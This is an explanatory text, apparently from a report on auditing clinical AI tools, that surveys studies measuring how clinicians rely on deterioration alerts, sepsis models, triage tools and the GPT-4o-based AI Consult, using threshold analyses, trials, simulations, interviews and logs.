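A hospital that sends every alert may still have a comparison group if the software uses a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 65, clinicians receive an alert for a patient who scores 65.2 but not for one who scores 64.8, even though the two patients are about equally sick. Researchers can compare patients just above and just below the threshold, a method called regression discontinuity.

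Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, used a threshold comparison at Stanford Hospital in California. The hospital's model, the Epic Deterioration Index, uses 31 clinical measures to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score reached 65, an alert prompted the patient's nurse and doctor to hold a "huddle", a short structured discussion with a checklist of possible reasons for the decline. The alert did not require any particular treatment.

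Between January 2021 and November 2022, 9,938 adults stayed on the four medical units that introduced the alerts. The main analysis covered the 963 whose highest score was within seven points of 65. The outcome was an escalation, meaning a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiopulmonary arrest.

Gallo and colleagues fitted one line to the escalation rates for scores below 65 and another to those above it, giving more weight to patients close to the threshold. The estimated effect of the alerts is the gap between the lines at 65. If the first line reached 30% there and the second began at 20%, for example, the estimate would be a reduction of 10 percentage points. Directly comparing all patients above and below 65 would have biased the estimate against the alerts, because a patient who scores 71 is usually sicker than one who scores 59.

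| Outcome | Difference at a score of 65, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any escalation | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| Any escalation or death in hospital | −7.0 | −16.6 to 2.6 |
| Transfer to intensive care | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |
| Any escalation, with scores hidden | 2.7 | −3.7 to 9.1 |

For the last row, Gallo and colleagues repeated the analysis with patients whose scores were calculated but not shown to clinicians. These patients were in the same units before launch or in other units without the alerts. Their escalations did not change significantly at a score of 65, so the main result is unlikely to come from some other peculiarity of that score.

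The size of the effect is much less certain. The interval for the main result nearly reaches zero. Gallo and colleagues also chose the seven-point range by hand because they thought an unusual data point had distorted the standard procedure's choice of 6.09 points. The estimates favoured the alerts at every range they tried, but the intervals included zero for ranges wider than nine points.

The study measured the combined effect of the alert and the huddle. A nurse who distrusted the score could still have joined the huddle and noticed that the patient was breathing too fast, so the result does not show that anyone relied on the score. A hospital that introduced the alert without the huddle could not expect the same benefit. Part of the reduction may also reflect a change in who responded, because staff decide whether to call the rapid response team and may be less likely to do so when the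 patient's own doctor has just come for a huddle.

The estimate applies only to patients near the threshold. Of the 771 patients with complete background data whose scores reached the threshold of 65, 421 had a highest score more than seven points above it. Gallo and colleagues suggest that an alert may be redundant for these patients because staff can already see how sick they are.

To study reliance, an auditor could use the same method with a clinician's action as the outcome. The emergency department tool described earlier recommends level 1 or 2 when a patient's estimated risk passes a threshold. If nurses gave a high urgency level to 40% of patients just below that threshold and 55% of those just above it, the recommendation probably changed the level for about 15 in 100 patients near the threshold. The auditor would need the exact probabilities from the model log, since the recommended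 levels alone don't show who was close to the threshold. The nurses must also not see the probabilities, or they might react to a risk just below the threshold almost as strongly as to one just above it.

### Randomising clinicians or individual alerts

Random assignment can cover all patients, not just those near a threshold. A hospital can randomise alerts, so that each nurse receives only some of them, or it can randomise nurses, so that some receive every alert and others none. Randomising alerts produces two similar groups of patients even with few nurses, but the comparison is valid only if seeing one alert does not affect how a nurse handles the next patient.

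Trials that hide alerts for some patients often wrongly assume that those patients receive the same care they would have received without the tool. After a month of good alerts, a nurse may accept them with less checking. She may also take the absence of an alert as reassurance, without knowing that the trial has hidden one. Patients with hidden alerts would then receive worse care than they would have without the tool, and the trial would exaggerate the tool's benefit.

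Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 accounted for changes in behaviour with repeated use. They propose measuring four effects separately. In the invented example below, four groups of nurses triage similar patients in the sixth month of a trial.

| Nurses' access to the AI | Correct decisions in month six |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
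| Received it for the first time in month six | 88% |
| Have had it since month one | 84% |
| Had it from month one and lost it in month six | 77% |

The immediate effect is the 8-point gain among nurses who have just received the AI. Nurses who have had it from the start do 4 points worse than these new users, which is the habituation effect. Together these make up the overall effect, a gain of 4 points:

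overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The fourth is the skilling effect, which compares nurses who no longer have the AI with those who never had it. Here it is −3 points, which suggests that nurses have lost some of their own skill. A trial that measured only the overall effect would show a modest benefit, but not that the benefit had halved since nurses first saw the tool, or why. The nurses could have become too trusting or begun to ignore the AI, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which.

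To estimate all four, they propose giving some clinicians the tool throughout and others not at all, while the rest gain or lose it at staggered times. This requires more clinicians than a simple two-group trial, so a department with few triage nurses may be able to estimate only the overall effect. The method is also designed for a model that recommends a single decision and does not change during the trial, so it does not neatly fit a language model that writes free-text advice.

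### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Two studies of a language model called AI Consult used random assignment, and one also used hidden outputs. Both took place in primary-care clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi, not in hospitals. AI Consult checks a clinician's notes, diagnosis and treatment for possible mistakes. It does not rank patients by urgency, but the studies are relevant here because they recorded what clinicians did after a warning.

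The software sends the record to OpenAI's GPT-4o each time the clinician leaves an important field. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up marks a serious concern, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but does not have to change anything.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. The abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. Penda had randomly given an AI decision support tool to about half of its clinicians. For the others, the tool ran in "shadow mode", checking the same fields and storing its responses without displaying them. OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers worked at OpenAI or Penda.

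The main measure from the log was the share of visits "left in red", meaning those where the final check of at least one category still produced a red response.

| Share of visits | AI visible, start | AI visible, end | AI hidden, start | AI hidden, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check red | 45% | 35% | 45–50% | 45–50% |
| Left in red | 35–40% | 20% | 35–40% | 40% |

At least 60% of early visits ended with no red warning outstanding, and nearly the same proportion ended that way in the hidden group, where nobody could see the tool. Without that group, an auditor could have concluded from the first figure that clinicians were responding well. Clinicians' ratings would have been just as misleading. They gave a thumbs up or down to only 12.5% of responses, and even in the first two weeks about 87% of these ratings were positive.

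The gap appeared after Penda made the tool faster and began coaching clinicians. Managers also told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it compared with colleagues'. As with the Stanford huddle, the later results measure the AI together with the effort to get people to use it.

Clinicians whose managers watch this rate also have a reason to clear red warnings, and they may be able to do that by adding a sentence to the notes without changing the patient's care. Korom and colleagues therefore had 108 physicians rate a random sample of visits without knowing which group each visit came from. After the first month, visits with the visible AI had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. However, the physicians also could judge only from the written record, and their agreement on what counted as an error was only fair, with kappas of 0.22 to 0.29.

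Fewer first checks were red, apparently because clinicians had learned which omissions triggered a warning and avoided them. An alert log would record fewer alerts and no response, so anyone counting responses would miss this change in what clinicians did. They also couldn't tell from the log whether clinicians had learned to treat patients better or to write notes that the model wouldn't flag.

The study also shows why hiding outputs is ethically difficult. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate died after a visit in which AI Consult produced several red alerts that the clinician could not see. In the group with access, an infant with low oxygen died after red alerts recommended oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not determine whether the clinician had seen them, because at that stage the alerts did not always appear and the software did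 not record acknowledgements. A hospital planning a silent period needs to decide beforehand whether someone will read the hidden alerts and when that person should intervene, even though each intervention weakens the comparison.

### The randomised trial of AI Consult

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a second, later study, which ran from April to July 2025. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. Clinical officers complete a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Treatment failure within 14 days included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, a missed diagnosis, and death.

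Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups' patients came from the 16 clinics in different proportions. One clinic, for example, contributed 585 patients without the AI and 90 with it. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

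Clinicians may still have used the tool's advice despite this result. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged that clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The trial report gives no such breakdown for yellow and green responses. Agweyu and colleagues had switched the tool off for the control group, so they could not measure how often clinicians would have done the same without seeing the advice. The percentages therefore measure agreement with the advice, and an unknown part of that agreement is reliance on it.

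The panel considered 91.8% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but it found the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians fully followed or rejected the advice in only 427 cases, so at least 289 of the 573 decisions to follow it in part must have been unjustified. An auditor who counted partial adherence as success would have missed them.

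Random assignment also did not guarantee that the control group was unexposed to AI Consult. A configuration error briefly gave some control clinicians access to it, and clinicians in the same building could discuss what they had learned from it. An auditor should check the display settings and logs to confirm that the outputs the trial meant to hide were hidden.

Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credited AI Consult with helping her catch a heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said. She may be right, but a trial could not settle it, because trials compare group averages and nobody can repeat this visit without the tool.

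The trial provides little evidence about overreliance because the panel judged only 42 of the 1,000 responses somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. That is too few to estimate precisely how often clinicians follow bad advice from a language model. To study this, researchers usually have to give clinicians bad advice on purpose, which they can do safely only with simulated patients or written cases.

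### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 physicians in a simulated ward in London with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then displayed advice that the researchers had written but presented as an AI's, and the physician chose the doses again. The advice was safe in four cases and unsafe in two, where it recommended doses that were far too high or too low.

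Physicians changed at least one dose in 46% of the 228 cases. When asked whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically, physicians said yes for 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% rejection rate for unsafe recommendations given in the abstract also includes cases in which the physician asked for a senior opinion.

The 83% would look reassuring in a log of accepted and rejected advice, but a physician can reject a recommendation and still move towards it. The researchers measured this with a formula, which Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, also used:

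influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (advised dose − first dose)

An influence of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the physician adopted it completely. If a physician first chooses 100 ml of fluid an hour, sees advice to give 500 and settles on 200, the influence is 100/400, or 0.25. A log would record a rejection, even though the patient would receive twice as much fluid as the physician first chose. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in influence between safe and unsafe advice, even though physicians were much more likely to say they would stop the unsafe advice. Auditors could apply the same formula to urgency levels, but the measure would be much cruder with only five levels.

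A log can also leave out the reason for a decision. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to talk the physician out of stopping the AI. Two physicians, both junior, gave in and accepted the unsafe advice. In a hospital log, their decisions would look like overreliance on the AI, with no sign that a colleague had persuaded them.

### What the physicians looked at

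Eye-tracking glasses provided usable data for 19 of the 38 physicians. These 19 looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with an average of about 960 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) compared with 700 for safe advice. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation, not the four explanations displayed with it.

Nagendran and colleagues found no strong evidence that physicians who looked more often at the screen moved their doses further towards the advice, or that physicians looked more at the explanations they rated as more useful. The study had only 19 physicians, so it could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, if eye tracking does not reliably show whether physicians relied on what they looked at, a log of how long a page was open is unlikely to do better.

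*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) argues that adopting or rejecting AI advice does not show whether someone went back to the original evidence. EHR logs can capture part of that check, such as a nurse reopening the blood results after an alert. But a missing check is weak evidence of automation bias. In the London simulation, physicians did not look significantly more at the chart, monitor or mannequin after unsafe advice than after safe advice, yet they stopped most of the unsafe advice. They had examined all three minutes earlier and may have remembered enough to recognise a dangerous dose.

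### Following part of the advice

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while they treated four sepsis patients on a computer, using real, anonymised records. For three of the patients, an AI model recommended amounts of fluid and vasopressor. The clinicians decided only whether to increase, reduce or maintain each treatment.

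The researchers identified four patterns in the recordings. Seven clinicians ignored the AI in every decision. Three either followed a recommendation completely or decided on their own, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. The largest group, twelve clinicians, negotiated by choosing parts of the advice to follow, change or postpone. In 14 of their 36 decisions with the AI, they agreed with it about fluid or the vasopressor but not both.

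Some clinicians accepted the advice but not its timing. One had no objection to a recommended vasopressor but wanted to give fluid first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. An auditor who looked only for a vasopressor order within an hour would count that as a rejection, while one who looked at the whole day would count it as acceptance, even if the patient's falling blood pressure had prompted the order. For advice with several parts, an audit should therefore record each part separately, along with the time of any matching action.

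In the same study, clinicians' choices matched the AI's on both treatments in about 42% of decisions when they could see its advice and 33% when they could not. Most of the 42% therefore probably reflects choices they would have made anyway. The 9-point difference is also uncertain, because the study was small and every clinician treated the patient without AI advice before doing so with it.

The AI may also have changed decisions without making them match its advice. Clinicians matched the senior doctors' majority choice, made without AI, in 63% of decisions without AI advice and 50% with it, though the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that departed from the senior doctors' choice, only six fully matched the AI. Advice that makes a clinician doubt her first plan can lead her to an option that is neither that plan nor the AI's. Agreement statistics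 and switch rates would both count this as a rejection of the advice.

### Why simulated rates do not carry over to wards

One reason is that simulations contain far more bad advice than a tool fit for use should give. In the London simulation, a third of the recommendations were unsafe. Physicians let through about 13 unsafe recommendations and 108 safe ones, so 11% of the advice they let through was unsafe. If only 4% of the recommendations had been unsafe and physicians had behaved the same way, that share would have been 1%.

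They would probably behave differently. A nurse who has seen hundreds of sensible suggestions may check the next one less carefully than a physician who has seen only a few and knows that researchers are watching. The unsafe doses in London were also extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge could exaggerate how often physicians would stop unsafe advice. It is much harder to notice a mistake when an AI suggests level 3 for a patient who needs level 2.

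The 11.3-point fall in accuracy in the 2023 experiment with 457 clinicians likewise depends on how often the biased model was wrong and how convincing its mistakes were. When a biased model persuades a clinician, as in this experiment, a hospital would log an agreement, so a model that underrates one group of patients may have a normal or even high agreement rate for that group. An auditor therefore needs to check whether the decisions were right for each group of patients.

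Simulations also tend to ensure that clinicians see the AI's output, whereas on a ward they may never see the alert. The physicians in London had to look at the recommendation and answer questions about it, with no time pressure and no other patients waiting. Both intensive-care studies also removed some protections that a hospital provides. In the study of 24 clinicians, eleven said they would have gathered more information at the bedside, such as by raising the patient's legs to test whether fluid would help. In London, physicians made one decision per patient and could not return an hour later to see whether the treatment was working.

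Some of these differences make simulated clinicians look safer than real ones and others make them look less safe, so a hospital cannot correct a simulated rate by adding a margin for error. It can use the simulations to decide what to record in its own logs, such as the dose or urgency level before and after the advice, which parts of the advice the clinician followed, and any request for a senior opinion.

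## Interviews and observation in hospitals

The logs of the invented sepsis alert do not show why Nurse Marsh dismissed it as "already being treated", or whether she spoke to Dr Novak, who ordered sepsis tests 16 minutes later. An auditor can interview them both to find out.

Interviews and on-site observation can show why staff acted as they did, what they said to each other, and what unofficial workarounds they used. They can also reveal AI use that the hospital doesn't log, such as a doctor consulting a personal chatbot. But people forget, and many clinicians would rather not describe themselves as relying on a machine.

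### Interviewing, shadowing and going through the log

In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer asks everyone the same open questions and follows up on interesting answers. Researchers then transcribe the recordings, label passages by topic, compare their labels and group them into themes. They often stop recruiting when new interviews add no new themes, a point they call saturation. Questions about events, such as "Tell me about the last alert you received," work better than questions about attitudes, such as "Do you trust the alerts?", because a nurse can answer them from memory instead of describing what sort of nurse she is.

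In shadowing, an observer follows a clinician through a shift and notes what is on the screen, what the clinician says and does, and when. At a triage desk, the observer might hear a nurse say "she looks like a 3" before the AI panel loads, which captures the nurse's first judgement without the hospital adding a question to the screen. The main drawback is that a nurse who normally ignores the panel may look at it because someone is watching. Shadowing is also slow when outputs are rare. TREWS flagged 6.7% of encounters, so an observer who followed 100 randomly chosen patients would see about seven with an alert.

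The third method, which researchers call stimulated recall, is to walk a clinician through the log of a recent case. The interviewer would meet Marsh within a day or two and ask what she remembers about the patient before showing her the log, so that her first account comes from memory. They would then go through the entries in order, and the interviewer would ask where she was when the alert reached ward phone 8, what she already thought was wrong with the patient, and why she chose that reason. The interviewer would wait until the end to ask what she would have done without the alert.

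Marsh might say that she had phoned Novak at 13:55 because the man was shivering, and that she chose "already being treated" because it was the closest option to "the doctor is coming". The alert would then have changed nothing, although the log looks like a success. The interviewer should ask Novak the same questions separately and check the phone records.

This method has its own bias, because once Marsh has seen that she dismissed a sepsis alert in 17 seconds, she has a motive to find a good explanation. Choosing cases at random, including ones where the clinician followed the AI, makes the invitation seem less like an accusation. It can also help the auditor find cases where the clinician agreed with the AI without thinking.

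Alert menus that lack the right option can lead clinicians to give misleading reasons. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) describes a sepsis alert at a Penn State hospital that used fixed clinical criteria. Its menu had no option for a patient already receiving treatment. In a 2022 survey, 67 trainee doctors found the alert or its companion tool unhelpful. Of these, 46 complained about alerts for patients already on treatment, and 23 asked for a menu option to say so. Without that option, a doctor could choose an untrue reason or open the chart without giving any, so an auditor counting the recorded reasons would miss the most common kind of redundant alert.

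### Who takes part

Recruitment tends to favour people who are comfortable with the tool. The TREWS researchers invited physicians and nurses who had used it for at least six months, then chose a mix of roles from those who replied and were available. Department leaders at Duke University Hospital invited the participants in Sandhu (2020), *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, and 4 of the 15 had helped to develop the system under study. Larsson, Siira and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating AI-based triage in primary care*, got the names of their Swedish interviewees from managers. In the Penn State survey, only 92 of 673 trainees replied.

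An auditor can recruit a better sample by using the alert log to identify nurses who dismiss nearly every alert, doctors who never respond and staff who mostly work nights. These people may still decline, but the auditor will at least know who is missing from the sample.

A small sample is often enough to detect a practice but too small to estimate accurately how common it is. If one nurse in ten uses a particular workaround, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one nurse who uses it. But if 2 of the 20 describe it, the true share could plausibly be from 1% to 32%. Even this range assumes that the sample is random and that everyone who uses the workaround admits it.

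### What TREWS users said

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports interviews about TREWS with 13 physicians and 7 nurses at a 285-bed community hospital between October 2018 and April 2019. Two research assistants who knew the system interviewed the clinicians at their workplaces. The research team included people who had developed TREWS, which may have made it harder for the clinicians to criticize the system.

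All 20 clinicians preferred TREWS to the rule-based alert it had replaced, which had kept reappearing for patients whose diagnosis was already clear. Most could not explain how the two differed, and some wrongly thought that TREWS also checked measurements against fixed limits. This did not seem to bother them, as they had learned what to expect by watching the system with different patients and listening to colleagues.

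Nurses and physicians described TREWS as a "second pair of eyes" that brought patients to their attention. In the emergency department, both used it to help decide whom to see next. One nurse said that staff tried to get flagged patients "in front of a provider a little bit quicker" or to start some of the work at triage. This matters for an audit because the published measure of adoption was whether someone had entered an evaluation on the TREWS page. A nurse who used the alert to move a patient forward but left the page to the doctor would not have counted as a user.

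| What clinicians said | What the logs could show |
|---|---|
| They followed their own judgement when they disagreed with TREWS. | Dismissals, but not how often doctors abandoned their own view and confirmed the alert |
| Alerts helped them choose whom to see next. | Which record they opened next, but not who they went to see or why |
| Nurses started some work early. | The times of tests and orders, but not what prompted them |
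| They had little time for the page's more advanced features. | That the page was open, but not which parts they read |
| Some clinicians would stop assessing patients for themselves. | Very quick confirmations, which could also come from doctors who had already examined the patient |

Physicians said that an alert might make them think of another diagnosis, but they did not consider this being swayed or influenced. The distinction matters less to an auditor than it may to a doctor's professional pride. If an alert makes a doctor consider sepsis and she then orders antibiotics she would not otherwise have ordered, it has changed her decision, even if she would not say it influenced her. The interviewer should therefore ask what she was thinking before the alert and what she did next, without using the word "influence".

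The log figures fit part of what the physicians said, since clinicians dismissed most of the alerts they evaluated and so were willing to disagree with them. The interviews cannot show whether the alerts influenced clinicians who confirmed false alarms, because they covered only one of the five hospitals and the researchers did not compare each person's answers with that person's log entries.

Several clinicians worried about overreliance, mainly in other people. One feared that many would "quickly default to having a tool tell them what to do" and added, "I've seen it happen." If all clinicians have seen colleagues rely too much on a tool but none think they do so themselves, at least some are wrong about their own behaviour. Asking about colleagues may therefore reveal behaviour that people won't report in themselves, though the answers can also be gossip.

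### Self-reported use and logged use

The best direct comparison of clinicians' accounts with the log comes from outside hospitals and concerns rule-based alerts, not AI. In *Provider Use of and Attitudes Towards an Active Clinical Alert*, Feblowitz, Henkin and colleagues (2013) surveyed primary-care clinicians in practices affiliated with a Boston hospital after a six-month trial of software that suggested diagnoses missing from patients' problem lists. They invited the 140 clinicians who had each received at least 20 alerts, and 103 replied.

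Seven of the 103 said they had received none. Others remembered the alerts but badly underestimated how many there were.

| How often clinicians said they received alerts | Average number logged per half-day session |
|---|---|
| Never | 2.84 |
| Almost never | 8.68 |
| Rarely | 3.41 |
| A few times per month | 5.55 |

Clinicians also knew little about their own responses to alerts. The correlation between how often they said they accepted alerts and how often the logs showed they did was 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means both measures rank the clinicians in the same order. The survey answers therefore accounted for only about 7% of the variation in clinicians' ranking by logged acceptance. An auditor who used the survey to find the clinicians who accepted the most alerts would have picked many of the wrong people.

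Feblowitz and colleagues conclude that evaluations should rely mainly on logs. That is right for counting clicks, but the mismatch between the logs and the survey answers is also evidence about attention, because a clinician who clears a box without reading it may honestly believe that she never received an alert. The researchers suggest that some clinicians spent little or no time on the alerts. Forgetting may also explain some of the gap, since the survey took place after the trial.

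In self-reports, clinicians show a similar reluctance to admit that AI influences them. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read head scans remotely for a national US network. Only two agreed that they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, and four said they looked less carefully at scans it had marked as negative. But 20 said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions, including at least 18 who did not say they trusted the AI in a disagreement.

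The survey was anonymous, which should have made it easier to admit to cutting corners, but people cannot report lapses in attention they did not notice. Del Gaizo and colleagues caution that the four answers do not measure behaviour. Seven respondents commented that the AI's result was sometimes late or unavailable when they were reading the scan, which suggests a way to check. An auditor could compare how long radiologists spent on negative scans when the result arrived before they started and when it arrived after they had finished. If they were consistently faster when they had the result, some were probably looking less carefully, although late results may also be more common at busy times, which could distort the comparison.

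Fear of blame can distort answers too. About a third of the 65 felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI. A radiologist with that worry may be unwilling to tell an interviewer that she ignores most of the AI's alerts, even if she has good reasons. An auditor therefore can't assume that self-reports always overstate clinicians' independence.

The Swedish interviews show that a written record may reveal little about how staff use an AI report. Larsson and colleagues interviewed 14 primary-care staff, so this evidence also comes from outside hospitals. The application produced an urgency score, a list of possible diagnoses and a summary of the patient's questionnaire answers. Staff often glanced at the report and were most interested in the patient's own description of the problem. One doctor said, "I don't rely on it," but added that the suggested diagnoses sometimes made things easier.

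The application did not send its output to the patient's record. Some staff copied the whole report into the record, some wrote a summary in their own words, and some did both. An auditor searching for copied text would count the first group as users and miss the second, although writing a summary requires more thought than pasting.

### Radiologists who opened every result

Observation can reveal differences that a usage log does not record. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports ten months of fieldwork with 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital. The fieldwork took more than 500 hours and covered over 1,000 cases. It included 33 interviews, 21 of which were informal conversations, some about recent patients, held while radiologists worked or took short breaks.

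The departments used AI to mark possible lung nodules on CT scans and possible cancers on mammograms, and to estimate the age of children's bones from hand X-rays. Although these tools are for diagnosis rather than triage, the radiologists faced much the same choice as a triage nurse with a suggested level. They formed their own opinion, looked at the AI output and decided whether to change their mind. In all three departments, the output differed at least in part from the radiologists' opinion in most of the cases observed, and it always came without an explanation.

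All the radiologists looked at the results, so a count of views would have shown full use everywhere, but their next steps depended on the department.

| Task | Usual response when the AI disagreed |
|---|---|
| Lung nodules | Radiologists zoomed in on the marked spot, scrolled through the neighbouring images, changed the contrast and checked earlier scans. They regularly changed their opinion. |
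| Breast cancer | They glanced at the marked area and dismissed it, often as something they had already judged harmless. |
| Bone age | They looked again at the same X-ray and the same textbook pictures, and rarely changed their opinion. |

One lung radiologist, Dr T, found that the AI had marked three spots he had not reported. He examined each, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another, Dr F, checked two unexpected marks and rejected both because they were normal bone. In a log of final decisions, Dr F's rejections would look the same as those of a breast radiologist who had hardly looked.

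Lebovitz and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The breast radiologists each assessed more than 100 patients on a typical day, averaging under three minutes per case, and training them to take the AI more seriously would not have given them more time. Most of them also felt that the AI added nothing to what they could see. The lung radiologists thought their AI caught things they missed, and CT scans gave them many more ways to check a suspicious spot than a single hand X-ray would.

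The researchers lacked full information on what later happened to patients, so they could not establish whether the breast radiologists were wrong to ignore the AI. In one case, a radiologist had called a woman back for more images because of an area that the AI had not marked, and a colleague then judged the area benign. Following the AI might have spared her the visit. The researchers also report that radiologists in the breast and bone-age departments sometimes accepted AI results without much thought, but nearly all the examples in the article show radiologists ignoring them. The article is therefore better evidence about neglected advice than about automation bias.

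This fieldwork was unusually productive because the hospital's radiologists were supposed to form an opinion before viewing the AI's, and they often explained their reasoning aloud to trainees. The observer could therefore hear the first judgement, see the AI's answer and watch the radiologist decide. An observer would have much less to record in a quiet reading room with no trainees.

When the AI service failed, Dr V messaged and phoned the technician, put the case aside and started another. She eventually went back, scrolled through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote her report without the AI. A model log might show the failure, but only the observer saw how much she wanted the result. An auditor could use logs to find other failures, then compare how long radiologists took and what they found during those failures with the same measures on ordinary days. If radiologists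 searched much longer when the AI was down, the AI may normally replace part of their search.

### Nurses between the model and the doctor

At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, emergency doctors receive the output of a sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, by phone. The system updates its risk estimates every hour and shows each emergency patient as a coloured card, with red for high risk and black for patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis. A nurse from the rapid response team, working remotely, reads the patient's record and phones the senior emergency doctor. If the doctor thinks sepsis is likely, the nurse checks that the right tests and treatments follow.

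Sandhu interviewed eight of these nurses and seven emergency doctors in early 2019, a few months after the system's launch. The nurses had developed their own calling practices, such as grouping several patients from one area of the department into a single call and not phoning just before a shift change. When a high-risk patient's record contained little information, they often waited for more before they felt confident enough to call.

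These habits would confuse an auditor who had only the times. Suppose a patient's card turns red at 18:10. The nurse waits until 18:40 for a blood result, sees that the doctors change shift at 19:00, and calls at 19:15 about this patient and two others. The record shows a 65-minute delay, which looks like inattention, although the nurse had the patient in mind throughout. The delay could still harm the patient, and the model was meant to give doctors that extra time. To shorten it, the hospital would have to change when nurses are expected to call and what information they need first, since reminding them to look at the screen would not help.

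Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call this effort repair work. They studied the same programme and found that the new system disrupted relationships between staff, and that nurses did most of the repair. Nurses had to manage the difference in rank between themselves and doctors, and judge how to present a risk score to someone who might resent the call. Elish and Watkins argue that such work is often hidden and undervalued. It also means two doctors could receive quite different advice from identical scores, depending on who phoned and how.

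The nurses may have disagreed with doctors even when they deferred to them. One told Sandhu that she did not argue when doctors said they weren't worried about sepsis, because they could see the patient and she was looking at a screen. If the hospital records the call's outcome as "not sepsis", an auditor cannot tell whether the nurse agreed. Some doctors had also asked early on whether the programme was related to lawsuits, and feared malpractice claims if they decided not to treat a flagged patient who then developed sepsis. That fear could have led them to order treatment they did not think the patient needed.

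One doctor described alerts that followed his suspicion of infection, whereas an auditor would assume the alerts came first. Whenever he ordered blood cultures, he said, "sixty minutes later I'll get a phone call from Sepsis Watch". He thought the model gave the order too much weight. If he was right, the model was partly detecting his suspicion, and the call might have had little influence on any antibiotics he ordered afterwards. An auditor can check this by using the model log and the order times to count how many cards turned red in the hour after a blood culture order, compared with other hours.

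Doctors also described effects beyond the flagged patients. One had become more alert to sepsis in general and imagined the nurses upstairs looking down on him. Others paid closer attention to a patient or ordered tests sooner even when they did not trust the prediction. If the programme made doctors more careful with everyone, comparing flagged and unflagged patients in the same department would underestimate its effect.

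In response to the interviews, Duke stopped requiring nurses to call about patients for whom the doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment. It also gave nurses more space for written comments. These comments could help an auditor because they record some of the reasoning that was shared only by phone in the first version of the programme.

### Recent fieldwork in emergency care

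Studies of AI in emergency departments are beginning to add observation to surveys. *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* examined a tool that looks for fractures on X-rays. Its survey drew 56 responses, from about two-thirds of the staff invited. The study concluded that clinicians appeared to rely heavily on the AI's diagnosis, although they considered it crucial that the diagnosis fit their own examination. This contrasts with the findings from the 65 teleradiologists. Emergency staff may find it easier than radiologists to admit that they depend on software to read X-rays, because reading X-rays is not their speciality.

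The same study found that the AI's analysis took eight minutes on average, and suggested that this delay could be the main barrier to using it. A clinician who looked at the X-ray and made a decision after five minutes would appear in a log to have ignored the tool, but an observer in the room could see that the AI's output wasn't ready yet.

*Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* surveyed nurses in nine Shanghai emergency departments between June and August 2025. Their triage tool uses vital signs and the patient's complaint to recommend one of four urgency levels. All the nurses had used it for at least three months, but the survey measured their intention to use it. Given the Boston results, an auditor should be cautious about treating stated intentions as evidence of what nurses do at triage.

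Some researchers have started fieldwork before any AI was in use. For *Unravelling emergency department triage in everyday practice*, researchers observed triage in three Danish emergency departments for about 90 hours over 21 days and held short interviews with staff, partly to inform the design of AI support. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), before introducing any AI-based information, two researchers joined six critical care teams on morning rounds in four hospitals to learn how the teams reasoned about sepsis.

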